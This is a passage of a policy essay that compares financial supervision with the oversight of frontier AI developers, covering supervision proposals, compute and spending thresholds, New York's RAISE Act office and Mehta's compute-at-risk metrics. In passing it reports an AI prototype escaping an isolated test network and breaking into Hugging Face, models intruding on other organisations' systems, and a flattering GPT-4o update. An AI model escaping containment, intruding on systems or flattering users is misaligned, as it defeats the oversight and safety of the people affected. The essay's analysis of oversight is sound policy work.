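An automatic limit would have overcome the examiners' hesitation if Congress or the regulators had tied it to the market value of the bonds or the share of uninsured deposits, both of which were available. Limits on AI, like those on banks, therefore need to be tied to a measure that changes before harm occurs.

### Wills on supervising AI developers

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes bank-style supervision for AI. By law, a company would have to agree to supervision before training a model above some level of computing power. Officials would begin with regular reports on the company's work, tests and safety measures, and could ask for more information, observe internal meetings and read internal documents. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk,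 they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Wills argues that continuous oversight suits a field where nobody yet knows the right rules. The most serious dangers are still speculative, and a detailed rule written now could soon be obsolete or stop useful work. Supervisors can learn first and impose requirements later. They would also see models that a company uses internally and never sells.

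He concedes that officials might use their discretion unfairly or defer to companies that pay far better than the government, and that the officials' files would attract hackers. In the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

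Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the information and discretion that Wills recommends. His proposal would be stronger if it also specified some findings that supervisors must respond to.

Others call for "dedicated continuous supervision", with a permanent team for each developer. They argue that the worst risks may arise while a company is training a model or using it for its own research, so checks timed to a release would miss them. A company would also find it harder to prepare its answers, because it could not predict the questions. The cost is manageable because so few firms are involved. Assigning 15 to 20 people to each of six developers would take 90 to 120 staff, somewhat more than the 71 in the AI Office's two units. METR's work inside Anthropic was a small, private version of this supervision, without a supervisor's legal powers.

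### Which firms to supervise

Wills would use computing power to decide which firms to supervise, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would use spending. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

Critics have two main complaints about computing thresholds. The first is that computing power is becoming a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that year. A model can also do better by spending more time on a question, without extra training. The second is that it is hard to define what counts as training. It is unclear whether the total should include failed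 training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

Some dangers come from the developer rather than from any one model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a model in wide use needs constant monitoring against new attacks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, whereas a lapse inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky.

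A spending threshold also changes less often than a technical one, and legislators can understand it. But it would miss a company that copied others' methods and built a dangerous model for $200 million, and a large company might avoid it by relabeling research as something else or moving it to an affiliate. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for other triggers, including combinations of them. They say who should be covered but leave open the harder question of how strict the supervision should be.

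### New York's oversight office

New York has gone furthest in the United States towards giving AI developers a standing supervisor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act gives rule-making power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rule-making and enforcement powers as broad.

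The law uses both kinds of threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must register and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Members of the public can also report incidents (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The office will also assess the large developers and publish annual reports (GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*).

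The office is very new. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The department knows how to run confidential examinations, protect companies' secrets and charge fees, and it has licensed crypto companies since 2015, but this experience does not give it staff who can test a frontier model. It also shares responsibility for the bank failures of 2023, since it supervised Signature Bank, which it closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

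The office would become a supervisor in the banking sense if its rules let it question developers whenever it chose and order changes, rather than only register them and collect their reports. The incident reports will add little at first, because New York shares California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which arguably did not cover even the Hugging Face break-in.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

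### Defaults for a missed deadline

Legislators can also write a rule into a statute that applies only if an agency has not issued its own by a certain date. American lawyers call this a "hammer". In 1984 Congress scheduled a series of bans on burying untreated hazardous waste, each to take effect except where the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by a fixed date. The agency met the last deadline in May 1990. Companies that produced waste had a strong reason to want the standards finished, since the alternative was a ban.

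An AI law could work the same way. If the responsible agency had no approved test for hacking ability by a given date, developers would be allowed to sell their strongest hacking models only to vetted organisations until it had one. Delay would then restrict developers' sales, which it would not do under the proposal to release models when the testers run late.

A harsh default may push an agency into issuing a bad rule just to meet its deadline, and a mild one will put no pressure on it. Legislators can also postpone the deadlines, as the EU did for medical devices. A temporary restriction on a few dangerous abilities would be easier to maintain than a general ban.

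### Mehta's three measures

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes something like bank capital requirements for AI models that developers use internally, which current rules cover least. Instead of holding more capital, a developer with a riskier model would need more safeguards, such as isolation from networks, outside audits and a limit on how fast it gives the model to more users.

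The first measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it acts as independently as any system seen so far, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many users and other systems as the most widely used model. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, has a compute-at-risk of 10^27 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10^26.

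The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access to the model. In Mehta's example, testers spent 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588, because the developer's own team spent 1,200 of them, which are weighted at 0.3. The third measure scores from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

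Mehta's example also uses illustrative thresholds. The strictest tier starts at a compute-at-risk of 5 × 10^25 and requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a safety score of 0.75. The example model scores 0.62, so it must stop writing to the company's production software until an independent audit, and the developer may not give it more users or tools.

Weighting the hours gives developers an incentive to open their models to independent testers, because that is the quickest way to meet the requirement. The example model is 412 weighted hours short. The developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make that up, while a government institute with full access to the model would need 412. Disclosing too little can also put a model in a stricter tier, because Mehta then uses the upper end of the plausible range. The example model's best estimate is 3.15 × 10^25, below the threshold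 for the strictest tier, but its cautious estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 is above it.

Developers would try to game these numbers, as banks do, so Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits and penalties for misreporting. Mehta also proposes a version of the countercyclical buffer, which would tighten requirements across the industry when capabilities surge. As with banks, officials would have to respond to a published indicator but could choose how.

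### Can anyone measure autonomy and reach?

A bank's loan has a contract, a balance and a record of payments, and regulators can base its risk weight on decades of defaults by similar borrowers. Even so, risk weights have been badly wrong, as they were for AAA-rated mortgage securities. Of Mehta's three factors, training compute is the easiest to measure, because a developer has records of its chips and how long they ran, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about what to include still apply. Reach is harder to measure, but an auditor could count users and list the systems a model can change.

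Estimates of autonomy depend mostly on judgement. Suppose assessors of the 10^27 model can say only that its autonomy is between 0.35 and 0.65 and its reach between 0.1 and 0.4. Its compute-at-risk is then between 3.5 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26, a range that runs from below the strictest tier's threshold to about five times above it.

The relative scale causes another problem. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy score of every older model halves, and the compute-at-risk of the model above falls to 5 × 10^25 although it is no safer. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but because the most autonomous model always scores 1, a jump in autonomy across the whole industry may barely change the total. To detect such a jump, supervisors would have to rely mainly on the benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities that Mehta adds to the surge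 indicator. A fixed scale, with set examples for each score, would be safer.

Reach can also change without the developer's knowledge. In July, OpenAI's prototype was on an isolated network and would have scored close to zero for reach, until it escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Mehta sets a minimum reach for capable models for this reason, but calls it "small". The incident suggests that a model being tested for hacking should be scored on the reach it would have if it escaped.

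Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with finance is limited, because AI has no accounts to audit, no investors who reprice a model's risk every day, and no central bank that can rescue the public after an AI system has spread out of control. Mehta also accepts that the numbers could give false assurance, and wants to calibrate them in trials before any law relies on them. Until then, the safest automatic limits for AI are probably those tied to things people can count, such as unread logs, overdue reports or a second escape from a test environment.

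## Does the comparison hold for AI?

Mehta's doubts about treating AI like banking apply to every lesson from finance. Those lessons are useful for AI only to the extent that four claims are true:

1. Late supervision was a main cause of the financial harm.
2. Supervisors could have acted sooner with the knowledge and powers they had.
3. AI supervisors are late for the same reasons.
4. What worked in finance would work on AI.

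### Did late supervision cause the harm?

The claim is easiest to defend for crypto exchanges. Japanese law already protected customers' assets, and FTX's customers in Japan could withdraw theirs two years before customers of the main exchange received anything. The whole group failed within days, so the Japanese rules probably explain most of the difference.

There is no such neat comparison for the 2008 crisis. The six Democratic appointees who formed the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called it avoidable. In their view, mortgage losses became a general crisis because large financial firms had too little capital and relied on debt they had to renew every night, and supervisors could have limited both. In *An Autopsy of the U.S. Financial System*, the economist Ross Levine (2010) gives the example of the SEC, which from 2004 oversaw the five largest US investment banks,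 whose parent companies controlled more than $4 trillion. He reports that the SEC had seven people to examine those parent companies and completed no major inspection in the year and a half before the banks collapsed. By the end of 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and the other two had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee, blamed US housing policy in a separate dissent, which he summarised in a statement for the Senate Banking Committee's *Reviewing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's Final Report* (2011). Congress had chartered two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to buy mortgages from lenders. After 1992, a set share of those mortgages had to be loans to people with incomes at or below the local median, and that share rose from 30% to 56% by 2008. Wallison argues that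 the companies met this quota by accepting weaker loans, and that competing lenders then lowered their standards too. He counted 27 million US mortgages that were subprime or otherwise risky by 2008, half of the total. Government agencies, or companies that the government could influence, bore the risk on 19.2 million of them.

Fannie Mae's records support part of this account. The company told investors in its 2006 annual report that it had relaxed some of its criteria to meet the quotas. Wallison gives more examples in Pollock's *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (2016), a collection of talks by former commission members, staff and other specialists. One is an internal forecast from July 2007 that meeting the quotas would cost $1.156 billion that year. Loans with risky features made up less than a third of Fannie Mae's business but caused 81% of its credit losses.

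The quotas are a much less convincing explanation for the whole boom. House prices rose steeply in California, where many homes cost more than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could finance. The commission found that the two companies' loans defaulted far less often than those securitised by other financial firms, and that their securities largely kept their value. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports that most studies found the quotas had a negligible effect on lending. Wallison also defines risky loans broadly. Of the $838 billion he lists at Fannie Mae, the company classed only $7 billion as subprime.

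The other three Republican appointees asked how American politics and deregulation could explain bank failures in Britain, Germany, Iceland and Spain. They also asked why Spain, Britain and Australia had housing bubbles when their mortgage systems were very different from America's. These questions were meant for the majority, but they are just as hard for Wallison to answer, since those countries had no Fannie Mae. Losses on American securities explain some of the foreign failures, and lax supervision abroad may explain others.

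Foote and colleagues, economists at regional Federal Reserve banks, blame a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. They examined foreclosures from 2007 to 2010 and found that 84% of the borrowers had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, while only 12% had a higher one. They conclude that replacing every complex mortgage with an ordinary fixed-rate loan would have prevented at most 12% of the foreclosures.

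This finding weakens the case against option ARMs because it means the jump in payments did not cause most foreclosures. But that reasoning assumes the same people would have borrowed without option ARMs. Under the bank agencies' 2005 proposal, a lender should have turned away anyone who could afford only an option ARM's minimum payment. In a brief response to the paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* adds that bad decisions by professional investors do not absolve mortgage regulators.

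More recent work suggests that lending standards did matter. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *What drove the 2003–2006 house price boom and subsequent collapse?*, compared explanations across US zip codes. The share of subprime loans and the presence of worse lenders were strongly related to local house prices in both the boom and the bust, while no measure of speculation was consistently related to them. But lenders may have lent more where they expected prices to rise. Di Maggio and Kermani's study of the OCC's 2004 decision also linked looser rules to a larger boom and bust. It is less open to that objection because the OCC, a federal agency, changed the rules for reasons unrelated to any county's housing market.

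Late supervision was therefore probably one of the main causes of the crisis, along with mistaken beliefs about house prices. Earlier action would have led to fewer bad loans and stronger banks, but it probably would not have prevented a fall in house prices.

### Could supervisors have acted sooner?

Levine thinks officials had both the information and the power to act. In 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks hold less capital against loans that they had insured with credit default swaps. A bank with $10 billion of business loans could cut its capital from about $800 million to under $200 million. The rule made sense if the sellers of the insurance could pay. By 2004 Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, worried about how little anyone knew about those sellers. By 2006, according to accounts that Levine cites, the Federal Reserve knew that AIG, one of the sellers, was becoming fragile,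 but it kept the rule.

Officials sometimes chose not to seek information about new financial products or the power to regulate them. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission called for more disclosure in the market for privately traded derivatives, which includes credit default swaps. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the SEC opposed the move, and in 2000 Congress exempted the market from most oversight. A month before Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the New York Fed was still trying to learn about the firm's derivatives contracts.

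Levine acknowledges that he offers no new data, and he relies heavily on books and news reports from after the crash. Some officials also sincerely believed that swaps made banks safer. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2005 that swaps had moved risk from banks to institutions with far less debt. It was also possible to know that AIG was weak without knowing that the financial system could collapse. The inquiry commission found that senior officials had at least debated whether there was a housing bubble, but did not see that its end could threaten the whole system.

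Option ARMs were not new, although others argue that they were too new to judge because most borrowers had not yet reached the payment jump. Foote and colleagues report that federal regulators approved the loans for wide use in 1981, and that by 1996 they were a third of new mortgages in California. That makes them far more common than GAO's description of a product for wealthy borrowers suggests. Supervisors had many years of records, but mostly for different customers, because the market had since grown and the range of borrowers had widened.

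Some banks noticed the danger in time to protect themselves. In October 2006 JPMorgan saw defaults rising among its subprime borrowers, found that its competitors were doing no better, and began to cut its exposure. Goldman Sachs changed course that December after its models failed to predict losses on mortgage trades. Thomas Stanton, who worked for the inquiry commission, describes both cases in Pollock's collection. They suggest that the danger could be detected, but by then the lending boom was nearly over. A supervisor who acted on the same evidence at the same time could have protected banks, but would have been too late to help most borrowers.

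Stanton also explains why legal power may not be enough. Even the largest banks might have only a few dozen examiners on site, who often had less knowledge, pay and status than the bankers they questioned. He thinks it was virtually impossible for examiners to ask a bank to limit very profitable business because of a risk that might appear at some unspecified time.

The best evidence for choosing between these accounts is what officials knew and wrote before the crash. It supports Levine and the commission's majority on mortgages, since by the end of 2005 officials knew that the existing rules had failed and had drafted a sensible alternative. It also supports the officials who say they did not foresee the danger to the whole financial system.

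| Main cause of the crisis | Remedy in finance | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision (the commission's majority) | Wider powers and more staff | Legal power over developers, and staff who can test models |
| Officials' own choices (Levine) | Outside review of supervisors | A body that can read an AI supervisor's files and publish its criticisms |
| Housing policy (Wallison) | Fewer quotas and guarantees | Fewer rules that reward risky releases |
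| Products too new to judge | Better data, sooner | Regular test results and incident reports |
| Mistaken beliefs about house prices (Foote and colleagues) | Banks that can survive a large fall in prices | Defences that work even if a model is more dangerous than anyone expected |

In *Guardians of Finance*, which Levine discusses in an interview with Brown University (2012), he, James Barth and Gerard Caprio proposed an outside reviewer called the Sentinel. It would have the right to any information it needed about financial regulation, but could act only by publishing its opinions. They argue that regulators often serve the industry they oversee, so giving them more power is not enough. A similar body for AI might have told the public whether the EU's AI Office was right to start with dialogue. Outsiders cannot judge this while the exchanges are confidential.

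Wallison's remedy may be useful for AI even if he is wrong about 2008, because governments both promote and supervise AI. A certificate that protects developers in lawsuits, like the one California's SB 813 proposed, could encourage careless releases if it were too easy to get.

In Pollock's collection, Philip Wallach of the Brookings Institution warns that many people choose a remedy for financial crises before looking for a diagnosis to match. The same could easily happen with AI, since people can cite the 2008 crisis in support of almost any proposal.

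### Are AI supervisors late for the same reasons?

Calling AI supervisors late assumes that they should already have done more. As far as anyone knows, the incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, so supervisors who have restricted nothing may turn out to have been right. It is easier to show that supervisors have been slow to obtain information and legal authority.

AI regulators lack information much as financial regulators did before the 2008 crisis. Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, points out in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, that before 2008 a "shadow-banking" sector of some $60 trillion did much the same work as banks, almost entirely unseen by regulators. Paech concludes that governments must require disclosure well before a crisis.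 This lesson applies to AI with few changes. The AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for documents after their models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

In the US, regulators' authority over AI is closer to their authority over crypto than over mortgages. No federal agency can block a model's release or require its developer to test it, so the inquiry commission's complaint that regulators had "ample power" does not apply to AI there. In the EU, however, the AI Office has had strong powers since August 2026, and the lessons of Washington Mutual apply to it directly.

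It is too early to say whether AI supervisors are reluctant to act, because few of them have any powers to use. Paech sees a general pattern in which governments "regulate, then hesitate". In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay some duties for high-risk uses of AI until 2028. This is weak evidence about how the AI Office will behave, because legislators made the decision and it did not change the duties of developers of general-purpose models.

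AI supervisors also often don't know what to require, which was less of a problem with mortgages. Comparing a borrower's income with the full monthly payment is a simple check, but nobody has a test that simple for whether a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Even METR's reviewers, who read Anthropic's internal risk report, could not confidently rule out such behavior. CDOs are a closer comparison, because neither the rating agencies nor the supervisors could reliably estimate how many mortgages would default together.

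The lessons about hesitation therefore apply more to some dangers than to others. Testers can already measure how well a model breaks into computers, so an official who has a worrying result and does nothing is in much the same position as the Office of Thrift Supervision was. For the danger that a model has unintended aims, faster decisions would not help much without better tests, so funding research on those tests should come first.

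### How AI differs from finance

Financial losses spread mainly through debt and shared exposures. When US technology shares collapsed in 2000, investors lost trillions of dollars, but no financial crisis followed. Foote and colleagues suggest this may be because reforms in the 1930s limited borrowing to buy shares. The fall in house prices did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed so much against housing. Bank supervisors can therefore reduce the danger by making banks hold more capital, without having to predict which asset will fail.

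A single AI model could do serious harm without any debt, for example by helping someone attack a power grid. Extra capital could compensate the victims but would not limit the damage. Capital rules are therefore a poor model for AI unless they require safeguards instead of money, as Mehta proposes. The more general lesson of preparing for a failure nobody predicted still applies to AI. It would mean isolating models during tests, limiting what they can access and repairing weak software before an attack.

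AI also has shared exposures. Paech notes that a few companies supply the chips, computing services and models that everyone else depends on. If thousands of firms rely on one model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, just as falling house prices hit every pool of subprime loans.

Governments and bankruptcy administrators can often repay lost money, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A model that runs only on its developer's computers, however, is easier to withdraw than a mortgage. OpenAI took only days to reverse an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, whereas an option ARM stayed in force until the borrower repaid, refinanced or lost the house. Intervention after release is therefore more reasonable for closed models than for open-weight ones, where approval before release is the only check that applies to every copy. Even so, withdrawing a closed model doesn't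 undo any harm it has already caused.

A bank needs a licence, and officials can close it and take it over. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, officials had a replacement running by Monday. Paech contrasts this with the chaotic response to Lehman Brothers and credits procedures prepared in advance. The procedures deserve only part of the credit, because officials decided over that weekend to protect all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit. Most frontier AI developers have no licence that a government could withdraw, and no authority could take over a developer and keep its models running for the customers who depend on them.

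But licences are less useful when revoking them is too drastic a step. The Office of Thrift Supervision could have closed Washington Mutual, but that was too drastic a threat to use against a profitable bank. It needed smaller penalties that it was willing to impose. An AI supervisor would probably find the power to suspend one risky feature, or to stop a model from reaching new customers, more useful than a licence.

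The small number of frontier developers makes supervision easier. Almost 9,000 lenders reported US mortgage data for 2006, while the broadest counts of leading AI developers include fewer than twenty companies. A government could afford a permanent team for each one under its authority. That would not guarantee good supervision, since the largest sellers of exotic mortgages all had federal supervisors. With so few developers, each one also matters more to the economy, which may make officials more reluctant to confront it. Many of the developers are in China, beyond the reach of American and European officials.

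Paech doubts the comparison mainly because finance and digital regulation differ in their goals. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability. Digital regulation has "no such common star", he writes, because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. International AI standards may therefore be harder to negotiate than bank capital rules were.

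Financial supervisors did not always share a goal either. Before 2008, US officials also wanted to spread home ownership and keep banks profitable, and stability took priority only after the crisis. AI regulators already agree on a narrower aim, preventing catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and the EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same dangers. Paech himself recommends binding cooperation where governments' interests align, and accepting differences elsewhere. So finance is a reasonable guide to cooperation on catastrophic risks but a poor one to rules on issues such as privacy or free speech.

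The idea that firms will be careful if they bear their own losses did not work well even in finance. Foote and colleagues calculate what would have happened if lenders had kept 5% of the $791 billion of subprime loans they made in 2006 and 2007. At a 35% loss rate, they would have lost about $14 billion:

$791 billion × 5% × 35% ≈ $14 billion

Eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages anyway. They had a strong reason to be careful, but they believed the loans were safe. An AI developer that is equally confident in its model will probably release it even if the developer would have to pay for any damage. Liability would still help victims, and insurers might ask questions that the developer had not.

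### The cost of acting too early

Some products that look dangerous do more good than harm. Foote and colleagues examined securitised US home loans from 2000 to 2005 that required no deposit or little proof of income. Two years after taking out the loans, about 10% or fewer of the borrowers were at least 60 days behind on payments. Even among borrowers with poor credit scores, more than 80% had kept up or repaid. A ban on such loans in 2003 would have kept many of these people from buying a home. But these figures make the loans look safer than they were, because rising house prices let struggling owners sell or refinance, and Foote and colleagues count both as success.

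Bad financial rules can also do damage for decades. Many US states once limited where in the state a bank could open branches. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1996) found that after states lifted these restrictions, annual growth in income per person rose by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Even half a point, sustained for 20 years, would make people about a tenth richer. Rocco Huang (2008) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found clear gains in only five of 23 cases, so the true benefit was probably smaller. The restrictions did not make banks safe either. Thousands of small American banks failed in the early 1930s, while Canada, whose banks had branches nationwide, had no failures. These rules mainly protected local banks from competition, so they show the harm a bad rule can do rather than the harm of caution about a new product.

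The Basel Committee estimated the costs and benefits of a precaution in 2010. Each extra percentage point of bank capital would lower a country's output by about 0.09% in the long run. Its median estimate of the total cost of a banking crisis was 63% of one year's output. A precaution is worth its cost if:

yearly cost < reduction in the yearly chance of disaster × cost of the disaster

An extra point of capital therefore pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.14 percentage points (0.09 ÷ 63), which means preventing about one crisis every 700 years. The committee was assessing its own proposals, so it may have been too optimistic, but the benefits would outweigh the costs even if the costs were several times higher.

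Nobody can do this calculation for AI, because there is no reliable estimate of how likely a disaster is or how much damage it would do. People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred will disagree about almost any expensive rule. They may agree more easily on cheap ones, such as a duty to report escapes from test environments or to check the logs of risky tests within a week. A four-week review before release costs more, but the expense is still modest. Broad restrictions are much harder to justify, and they can also reduce safety, for example by preventing organisations from using a model like Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software.

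Waiting also has drawbacks, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. Paech cites the EU's decision to exempt some AI systems already in use when its new deadlines arrive. The longer the EU postpones those deadlines, the more systems will be exempt. A legislature that is not ready to restrict anything could at least avoid promising exemptions for systems released in the meantime.
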